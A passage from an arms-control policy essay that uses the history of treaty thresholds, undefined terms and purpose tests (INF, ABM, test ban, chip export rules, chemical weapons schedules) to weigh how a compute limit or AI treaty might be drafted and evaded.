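If the small laboratory in the test case downloads gpt-oss-120B, its training run adds only 1% to the original compute, so both a 5% rule and the EU's one-third rule would treat the result as the same model. SALT's negotiators avoided relying on a single quantity by also counting a missile as new if its fuel changed, whatever it weighed. An AI rule might similarly count a model as new if a developer gives it tools and trains it to work unsupervised, which would cover the laboratory's model.

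Drafters could copy the fixed baseline more directly by having officials always compare a model with the original release. A company then couldn't avoid the rule by splitting its post-training into small rounds. But the compute used to train an openly released model is often about as uncertain as the SS-13's throw-weight was.

### Missiles between 500 and 5,500 km

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a government couldn't make a long-range missile legal by testing it only over short distances.

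In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing an illegal cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said in January 2019 that the missile could fly only 480 km. It showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister, but a canister does not show how much fuel the missile holds. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States did not publish its tracking data. NATO governments accepted the American finding. Outsiders had to decide whom to trust until October 2025, when Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and one had flown more than 1,200 km.

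In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had developed the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with an illegal range.

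MIRI's draft might allow a similar combination. A laboratory could train a very large model under an exemption for medical technology, then retrain it for general use in a run below the 10²³ limit on post-training. Inspectors would also have to approve the second run, but they would catch this only if they reviewed both runs together.

#### Russia's counter-charges

Russia made accusations of its own, which were about the treaty's wording. The American missile-defence base in Romania uses the Mk 41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles when installed on ships. Russia said the launchers in Romania were therefore banned. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on land, and it flew more than 500 km. Russia took this as proof,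 although the launcher was not one of those in Romania.

Russia also complained about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons. A large armed drone fits this description. The United States answered that a drone returns and lands, so it is an aircraft, not a missile. Americans would probably have found this distinction obvious in 1987, but the treaty didn't include it because nobody was flying such drones yet.

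The 500 km figure could not settle either complaint, because both sides agreed on how far the weapons could fly. An AI rule that sets a threshold in computing operations will still need to define what the threshold applies to, such as a "training run", and developers may later find a way to improve models that the definition doesn't clearly cover.

### Chips built to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision therefore gets the same score. An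 H100, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 15,840.

Nvidia could therefore stay legal by reducing only one of the two figures. It sold China the A800 and the H800, which had the same processing scores as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed from the rule. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. A lower tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips that packed more processing into each square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

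| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

The H20 calculates much more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory faster. Memory speed matters when a chip is running a finished model, because the chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters than calculating with them. Reasoning models, which produce very long answers, made this kind of work more important soon after the rule came out. Officials had measured the H20 correctly, but the score no longer reflected everything they cared about.

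Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control it the next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and it reversed course three months later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for somewhat better chips. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That range includes Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. The government made the change because it had changed its mind about what China should be able to buy, not because anyone had found an error in the old number.

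### Which of these problems a compute limit would share

| Limit | What people mainly disputed | Would a compute limit share the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | The facts, because some governments hid the true weight | Yes, wherever developers report their own totals |
| Nuclear tests | The measurement, especially the geology correction | Partly, when outsiders have to estimate a run |
| New missile types | The measurement of the old missile | Yes, for modified models with unknown original compute |
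| Missile range | The facts about the 9M729, and the words for launchers and drones | Yes, for secret runs and for terms such as "training run" |
| AI chips | The number, and whether it still matched the danger | Yes, as training methods improve |

Scher and colleagues are right that numbers prevent one kind of argument, since none of these governments disputed what a kiloton or a kilometre was. The unit in their treaty is also fairly hard to manipulate. The treaty counts either the operations a developer performed or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit doesn't lower the total for the same number of operations.

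Negotiators fixed the measurement problems, at least for nuclear tests and new missiles, by agreeing to exchange data and admit inspectors. This would probably be easier for compute, because developers already keep detailed records of their training runs. But a government that hid a training run could deny it, as Russia denied that its 9M729 missile exceeded the range limit.

Of these cases, the chip controls are the most worrying for supporters of a ban. Nvidia obeyed the rules and published its specifications, and its customers still got much of what the rules were meant to deny them. Under a compute limit, a developer with a more efficient training method could likewise reach much of the capability the limit was meant to prevent while staying below 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors could count every operation correctly without finding a violation.

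## How undefined words fared in the ABM Treaty and the nuclear test ban

Negotiators sometimes leave a key word undefined on purpose. They may hope it will cover weapons nobody has invented yet, or simply want to finish the treaty. Critics expect each government to interpret the word later in whatever way suits it. Drafters of an AI treaty face the same choice over words such as "development" and "control". The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 both relied on undefined words, with different results.

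### The wording of 1972

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The treaty allowed each country small defences at two fixed sites, later reduced to one. Article V forbade both countries to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

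The treaty did not define any of those three verbs. Article II did define an ABM system by its function, which was to counter long-range ballistic missiles or their parts in flight. It then described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, covered future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, with components that could replace the interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such systems, the two governments would discuss specific limits and would have to amend the treaty before either could deploy them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985).

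Secrecy explains some of the vagueness. The United States was researching fixed, land-based lasers that might shoot down missiles. The US government told its negotiators to protect that research and to ban mobile versions of any future technology, but not to reveal what the technology might be. The Soviet negotiators reasonably asked how they could limit devices that the Americans would not describe.

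### The 1985 reinterpretation

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a nationwide missile defence, possibly with lasers in space. American officials had until then read Article V as banning tests of such lasers. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser said on television that the treaty allowed them (Harbour 1989, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). He relied on a study that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had finished in two and a half weeks.

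Irish, in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, quotes two reactions from that month. The columnist Anthony Lewis thought the treaty's meaning had been plain for 13 years. Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon official, was "astonished by the rather large gap" between the treaty and what people attributed to it.

| Work on a space-based laser | Traditional ("narrow") reading | Sofaer's ("broad") reading |
|---|---|---|
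| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned unless both governments agree |

Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered Sofaer in a series of 1987 studies. Republican staff on another committee defended the broad reading in a report whose findings appear in the Congressional Record's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987).

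#### The text

Sofaer argued that an ABM system had to consist of the components listed in Article II. On this reading, a laser was not an ABM system, so Article V did not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D did, and it restricted deployment but not testing. He added that if "ABM system" already included lasers, the treaty's general limits on deployment would cover them and Statement D would be redundant.

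Nunn replied that the term "ABM systems" can't mean only the equipment of 1972, because Statement D itself uses it for the future devices. Statement D also had a separate purpose, to distinguish devices that could replace a radar or an interceptor from those that only assisted one, which the treaty allowed.

Harbour also argues from punctuation. "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts" describes what Tom did, but without the comma the pies seem to be throwing away the crusts. Article II has a comma before "currently consisting of", so the list describes the systems of the time without limiting the definition to them. She is right about the grammar, but a comma is weak support for a rule about nuclear strategy.

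The Republican staff pointed to another part of Article V, which bans launchers that reload rapidly but doesn't mention lasers that can fire continuously. They concluded that the article's drafters were thinking only of rockets. But a specific rule about launchers doesn't necessarily narrow the general ban that precedes it.

#### The negotiations

Sofaer said that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly refused to limit future systems. But according to the American record of a meeting in September 1971, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that Article V covered "any type of present or future components". Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have meant better rockets and radars.

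That December, the Soviet negotiators proposed linking the definition in Article II to the list with "namely" or "consisting of". Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, offered "currently consisting of" instead, so that the definition would cover future systems. The Soviets accepted the next day and told him that some of their colleagues had strongly objected.

The Republican staff emphasised another part of the same exchange, in which Garthoff said that any limits on future systems would appear elsewhere in the treaty. This doesn't contradict Nunn's account, because Article II contains only definitions and the limits are in other articles.

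#### What the Senate heard

In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators in writing that the ABM Treaty banned the development of ABM systems in space but allowed work on lasers at fixed sites on land. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty and complained that it would prevent the development of lasers in space.

Nunn accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting this record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sofaer withdrew his claim that the record supported him and blamed young lawyers on his staff. He still called the broad reading "fully justified" by the text and the negotiations, the paper reported in *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

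The Republican staff had a better point about how little attention senators had paid. Of the 88 who voted for the treaty, only two mentioned the development of future systems in the debate. Hiram Fong thought the treaty allowed it, and Strom Thurmond disagreed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser at the time, later said people had regarded the technology as "science fiction".

#### Later conduct

Supporters of the broad reading quoted the Soviet defence minister, who said in 1972 that the treaty put no limits on "research and experimental work". But the narrow reading also allows research, as well as tests at fixed sites. Nunn cited a 1976 conversation during talks on another treaty, in which Karpov explained that "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because it had no end date. In June 1985, four months before the American announcement, the chief of the Soviet general staff wrote in *Pravda* that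 the treaty banned testing lasers in space.

Nunn had the stronger case on all four kinds of evidence, and every senior American negotiator of the treaty except one agreed with him. The question still took years to settle. Congress refused to pay for tests that the narrow reading prohibited. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union refused to sign START unless the two sides agreed on what the ABM Treaty meant. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

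The Reagan administration gained little in return. An internal 1985 paper, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, advised that the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty already allowed SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme.

### Where "development" begins

Both readings allowed research, so governments needed to know where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working version) left the laboratory for field testing. He said the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way. One reason for drawing the line there was that neither country could observe work inside the other's laboratories.

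In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a much wider definition of "development" for a new agreement on space weapons. It would have included scientific research, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. But the Soviet side acknowledged that a ban on preparing papers in a laboratory would be hard to verify, and suggested that the ban might begin with outdoor tests. Smith had drawn the line in roughly the same place 13 years earlier.

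Smith's line suited missile defences because a laser has to leave the laboratory before it can shoot anything down, but an AI model can be dangerous without leaving the data centre that trained it. If a treaty banned "developing" superintelligence and its members treated public release as the equivalent of field testing, a company could build a superintelligence and use it internally without breaking the treaty. The laboratory in the test case could also let its model run AI experiments for years, as long as it never released the model.

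A ban on AI development therefore has to start earlier, and Smith's reasoning helps to decide where. Other governments might notice a very large training run, but a better training method may start as a few pages of notes. A treaty that banned only what outsiders could observe would cover large runs but not most research.

MIRI's draft covers both, but it would have to rely on informants and each country's own police to enforce most of the research ban. The British bill would be easier to enforce because British police can question employees and seize computers, which foreign inspectors usually can't do.

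### Tests "in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty also barred both countries from testing other equipment, such as anti-aircraft radars, "in an ABM mode". The negotiators couldn't agree on a definition, so the American delegation published its own. Under that definition, a radar was being tested in ABM mode if it took measurements during an interceptor test at the same test range, unless it was there for safety or to record the test.

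In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw a Soviet anti-aircraft radar operating during ABM tests. The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from the two countries met privately at least twice a year. The commission had no power to rule on a complaint, but the Soviet Union soon stopped the activity.

In 1978 the commissioners agreed on a definition. An anti-aircraft radar that tracked a missile met it only if an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. In 1985 they added restrictions on using air-defence equipment during ABM tests.

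In 1990 the US government reported that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban as the Americans had defined it in 1972, but that it knew of no violations of the definition agreed in 1978. The 1972 definition was an American statement that gave the US grounds to complain but didn't bind the Soviet Union. The 1978 text was classified, so the public couldn't check either claim.

Negotiators had a similar problem with test ranges. According to documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation said in May 1972 that both sides already understood which sites were ABM test ranges. In 1975 the Soviet Union moved an ABM radar to the Kamchatka peninsula and said the site there was a test range too. The two governments then had to negotiate a procedure for naming test ranges.

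American officials also interpreted the ABM Treaty's undefined terms in their favour. A 1988 Pentagon memorandum argued that Zenith Star, a planned experiment that would fire a space-based laser at rockets, was not a test in an ABM mode, partly because the target rockets would be accelerating downwards, whereas missiles accelerate upwards. It also argued that the laser couldn't substitute for an interceptor, partly because its batteries would last half an hour and then need a day to recharge.

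An AI company could defend a dangerous model in the same way. It might limit an agent to half an hour of work at a time and say that the agent couldn't complete a research project on its own. A capability test should ignore any such limit that engineers can remove in an afternoon. FAS argued in 1987 that a stricter reading of the ABM Treaty would cover many SDI tests, and that the two governments should update the treaty periodically as technology changed.

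### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 km from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. This one faced north-east over Soviet territory. But the treaty didn't limit radars for tracking satellites, and the Soviet government said this was one.

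The same building could be used for early warning or for tracking satellites, so the United States based its case on what its intelligence agencies could see from outside. The radar resembled eight other new Soviet early-warning radars in design and would fill a large gap in their coverage. Its position and direction made little sense for tracking satellites.

An American congressional team visited the unfinished radar building in 1987. They found ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast, so the radar was unlikely to be meant for guiding interceptors in a nuclear war. It was most likely an early-warning radar in a place the treaty didn't allow, where it would be cheaper to build than in the far north-east. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, and a month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that it violated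 the treaty.

Under the rule about location, the United States did not have to prove that the radar could guide interceptors. But the exemption for satellite tracking made the radar's purpose matter again, which helped the Soviet government hold out for six years. The reinterpretation also put the American complaint at some risk. The 1985 paper published by the Office of the Historian warned against reading sentences in isolation and advised keeping the Krasnoyarsk case intact.

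Data centres raise a similar problem, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers. If a treaty limited only training, inspectors would have to tell the two apart by outward signs, such as the heavy traffic between chips that large training runs usually need. This sign is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because much of the computation consists of running the model.

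### Speeds and ranges in 1997

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles as long as they had no "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles". By the 1990s the United States was developing much better defences of this kind, and there was no agreement on how capable they could be. In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements that distinguished these from defences against strategic missiles. The Acronym Institute has published the documents.

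The agreements replaced most of the judgement about capability with numerical limits. A defence was legal if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 km a second and its owner never tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 km a second or further than 3,500 km. An intercontinental missile with a range of 10,000 km reaches about 7 km a second, clearly above the limit for targets. Governments can also observe a target's flight, but can only estimate what an untested defence might do.

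For faster interceptors, the negotiators agreed only on the limits for targets and a ban on basing the interceptors in space. Each government would still judge for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty's original wording, so the numerical limits settled only the easier cases.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* complained that the new limits would extend the treaty to defences it had never restricted. President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so nobody learned how well the numerical limits would have worked.

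### Why the test ban doesn't define a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bars "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define either phrase. Early in the negotiations, American officials wanted to allow explosions equal to about 1.8 kg of TNT, while Russia and France wanted to allow explosions measured in tons. In August 1995 France and then the United States announced that they would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers later agreed to this "zero-yield" standard.

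The Clinton administration later told the Senate that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably have caused problems. A definition would have had to separate banned explosions from the experiments that each country wanted to continue, and those experiments involve secret weapon designs. The negotiators had a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which also doesn't define a nuclear explosive device.

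Zero yield can't mean that no experiment may release nuclear energy, because even some permitted experiments release a little. The usual test for experiments with weapon materials is whether a chain reaction sustains itself. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation has k times as many neutrons as the one before, then:

neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × kⁿ

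With k at 0.95, the number of neutrons falls to 8% of its starting level after 50 generations, and the reaction dies out. With k at 1.05, it grows to more than 11 times its starting level over the same period. An experiment is subcritical if k stays below 1 and supercritical if k rises above 1.

In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium or uranium. This raises the neutron multiplication factor slightly above 1, so a chain reaction begins, but it stops before it releases much energy. American scientists carried out about 35 of these experiments in 1960 and 1961 to check that warheads wouldn't explode by accident. The United States was then publicly observing a pause in nuclear testing, but President Eisenhower's advisers had decided that the experiments didn't count as nuclear tests. The test ban's negotiators in the 1990s therefore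 knew how a government might use the lack of a definition.

| Experiment | Nuclear energy released, as TNT | Status under the zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Almost none | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear | Up to about 2 kg | Banned |
| Laser fusion, such as an American experiment in 2022 | About 0.75 kg | Allowed |
| Low-yield weapon test | Usually tons or more | Banned |

Laser fusion is legal even though it can release more energy than some hydronuclear experiments, so a limit on energy alone would not have matched what governments wanted to ban.

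### The charges against Russia and China

American officials have accused Russia since 2019 of carrying out supercritical tests, which Russia denies. In late 2025 President Trump called for American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. The White House didn't specify whether this meant nuclear explosions, according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* (2026). TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that Trump meant a response to what Russia and China were already doing, not huge explosions in the atmosphere. The meaning of "equal basis" therefore depends on tests that Russia and China deny conducting.

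In its most specific charge, the United States says China exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports the American claim that China muffled the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting it off in a large underground cavity. The head of the organisation that monitors the test ban replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

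Yeaw then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. He thought it was almost certainly a supercritical explosion. Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, studied satellite images of the site and found no conclusive evidence either way. China called the charge "outright lies".

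A better definition wouldn't settle this dispute, which is mainly about what happened. Neither accused government has publicly argued that supercritical tests are legal, and Russian officials told their own parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would break the treaty. The legal limit is far below the 500 tonnes that the monitoring network can detect, which is 250,000 times the energy of a 2 kg hydronuclear experiment. TASS notes that the monitoring organisation confirmed Russia's compliance after the 2019 accusation, but the network couldn't have ruled out tests that small.

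*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment meant to help the United States recognise muffled tests. On-site inspections would help more, but they can't begin until the treaty takes effect. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but the United States and China have never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

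The missing definition could still become a problem. A government that wanted to resume very small tests without leaving the treaty could argue that the text never mentions zero yield. Its opponents would have to answer with speeches and testimony from the 1990s, much as Nunn had to answer Sofaer.

### Wording for an AI treaty

Much of the 1985 dispute came from a definition that gave a function and then a list without stating which one controlled. An AI treaty could cover any system with the stated abilities "whatever technique it uses", and specify that any listed techniques are only examples. MIRI's restriction on paradigms beyond machine learning could also cover unforeseen techniques, but it is very broad.

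The drafters would also have to decide how to treat a new AI technique at each stage, which might be research, training, internal use and release. Agreed Statement D covered what governments should do before deploying a new kind of missile defence but not before testing it, and Sofaer based his case on that gap. An AI treaty could allow small experiments with a new technique but require approval before anyone used it in a large training run. Requiring approval only before release would leave the same gap as Statement D.

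Negotiators should record what they think a treaty's words mean in a public text that all of them sign. For the 1972 ABM Treaty, the best evidence of the shared meaning was in secret American notes. The Senate tried to prevent a repeat in 1988, when it approved the INF Treaty on condition that later presidents keep to the meaning the executive branch had explained to it. Biden and Ritch describe how this repudiated Sofaer's theory that a president could usually disregard such explanations. However, the Senate's condition couldn't bind the Soviet Union.

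Worked examples would make a signed record more useful. American and Chinese negotiators could each say whether the small laboratory in the test case is "developing" a banned system, and they would find out before signing if they disagreed. Governments could do the same for the British prime minister's proposed agreement that humans must retain "control" over AI, by saying whether a person who approves forty plans without reading them is in control.

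Some examples would be hard to write because a government might not want to describe a training method that its rivals lack. Negotiators could describe such a method by its effect, for instance as one that halves the compute needed for a given ability. If they still couldn't agree on an example, they could record the disagreement and state which rule applies until they settle it.

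## How purpose tests fared for chemical and biological weapons

Supporters of purpose tests expect juries, inspectors or rival governments to infer a project's purpose from its plans, equipment and scale, while critics expect anyone with a forbidden aim to claim a permitted one. Governments have argued about this for half a century over biological and chemical weapons, because many of the materials used to make them are also used to make vaccines, plastics or pesticides. Two treaties therefore ban these materials unless their owners hold them for a permitted purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

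### The criterion in the two treaties

The older purpose test is in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax but would struggle to justify a tonne. A second clause bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment designed to spread these materials "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

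Early on, Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment that second clause covered, and the United States objected. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the United States read the clause as covering items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the banned one, or that their makers intended them for it. The Red Cross comments that few items would meet those criteria. A crop sprayer, for instance, can spread either pesticide or anthrax.

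The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a more detailed version. Its Article II, published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention), starts by treating every toxic chemical as a weapon. "Toxic" covers anything whose chemical action can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The article then exempts chemicals that their owners intend for permitted purposes, as long as the "types and quantities" fit those purposes. There are four kinds of permitted purpose:

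- peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on the chemical being poisonous
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control"

The requirement about types and quantities matters because outsiders can check it without knowing anyone's intent. If a factory says it makes pesticide, inspectors can ask whether pesticide makers use the chemical and whether the amount matches the factory's sales.

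A water company can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written after a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, explains that the same gas is a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to harm people.

#### A poisoned doorknob

Read literally, a definition this broad also covers petty crimes. After discovering that her husband had made another woman pregnant, Carol Anne Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's letterbox, front doorknob and car door handles (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the convention, and the Justice Department argued that hurting a rival was plainly not a "peaceful purpose".

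In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover an "unremarkable local offense". Three justices thought the law's words did cover it, but that Congress had no power to punish such a crime. The majority's result was sensible, but reaching it meant departing from the plain wording. A broad purpose test in an AI statute could be similarly unpredictable, since nobody would know which minor cases the courts would exclude until someone had been prosecuted.

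### Why the chemical convention also has lists

The chemical convention combines its purpose test with lists. Under Article II, whether a chemical is banned depends on its purpose. An annex sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry uses them. Members must declare work with more than certain amounts of the listed chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the declared sites.

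| List | What it contains | Example | When a site must declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons chemicals with little or no permitted use | Sarin | From 100 grams a year in a research laboratory |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry doesn't make in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year for most precursors |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year |
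| None | Everything else | Chlorine | Never for chlorine, but large plants making unlisted organic chemicals must declare themselves |

OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the treaty's lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so someone who invents a new poison for use as a weapon breaks the treaty even though the poison isn't on any list.

The drafters wanted both a purpose test and a list of chemicals because each does something the other can't. Daniel Feakes, a researcher who had worked at the OPCW, explains in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that companies would not accept inspectors who could investigate all of the millions of unlisted toxic chemicals. A list lets inspectors check things that a laboratory test can establish, such as whether a plant contains a particular chemical.

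Each government is supposed to police everything else on its own territory. Feakes thought this was the weak part of the system. At the end of 2001, about a quarter of members had not told the OPCW which office was responsible. Many had no law to carry out the convention, and a law that bans only the listed chemicals doesn't meet a member's obligations. Some governments had also tried to restrict the convention to the lists. That would have suited them, because inspectors already concentrated on the lists, but it would have made every new poison legal until members agreed to list it.

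An AI treaty could divide enforcement in a similar way, with inspectors checking training runs above a fixed number of operations and national courts applying a broader ban on attempts to build superintelligence. Feakes's evidence suggests that some countries would enforce only the training threshold.

### Novichoks and the slow list

Soviet chemists began developing a new group of nerve agents, the Novichoks, in the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but left them off the schedules. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they did so because they didn't want to expose their sources and feared that publishing the chemistry would help others make the agents. Publishing a list of banned AI training methods would carry a similar risk, because readers would learn from it which methods work.

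In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Three months later a local couple found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied being involved or having researched such agents. But Russia didn't argue that the agent's absence from the convention's schedules made it legal, and the convention gave no basis for that argument.

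#### Adding them to Schedule 1

Article XV of the convention sets out the procedure for changing a schedule. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families, and Russia submitted a rival proposal a few weeks later. Russia's proposal listed a much smaller part of those two families, along with one more Novichok, some American nerve agents from the Cold War, and a group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff thought did not belong in Schedule 1.

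| Step | Time allowed | What happened to the three countries' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A member proposes a change | No limit | October 2018 |
| The OPCW's head evaluates it | 60 days | December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receiving the proposal | In favour, 14 January 2019 |
| Any member may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected, 9 April 2019 |
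| If anyone objects, all members decide | Their next annual meeting | Approved, 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after official notice | 7 June 2020 |

The dates of approval and effect come from OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The new entries would have taken effect around October 2019, but Russia's objection delayed them by about eight months. Russia effectively withdrew the objection once the other members were ready to accept most of Russia's own list. The entries took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack and were the first change to the schedules since the convention began in 1997.

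Novichok agents were banned as weapons throughout the delay, but until June 2020 nobody had to declare a Novichok laboratory for inspection. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would never have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before the new entries took effect.

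#### Billions of compounds and one gap

The new entries are extremely broad. Each of the two families has a fixed core with four places where a chain of up to ten carbon atoms can attach. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, works out how many compounds one family covers. There are 879 possible chains. Two of the places can also take a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are interchangeable, which leaves 879 × 880 ÷ 2, or 386,760, different pairs. The total is therefore:

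880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3×10¹¹ compounds

Ring-shaped chains and salts would add many more. Yet Costanzi and Koblentz noticed in April 2020 that the entries left out a family of Novichoks whose molecules combine the core of one new entry with the side branch of another. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, the OPCW found an unlisted nerve agent with features of the same two entries, which fits the missing family well.

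The list of 300 billion compounds did not include the next one a poisoner used, about ten weeks after the list took effect. The general purpose criterion covered the new agent from the start, but it could not be used to identify the poisoner. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgment, did not address the questions. None of the 45 then requested a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for examining a suspected site at short notice, which no member had used since 1997.

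### What counts as law enforcement

The Novichok disputes were about facts. The exemption for law enforcement produced a real dispute about purpose, because the convention doesn't define the term.

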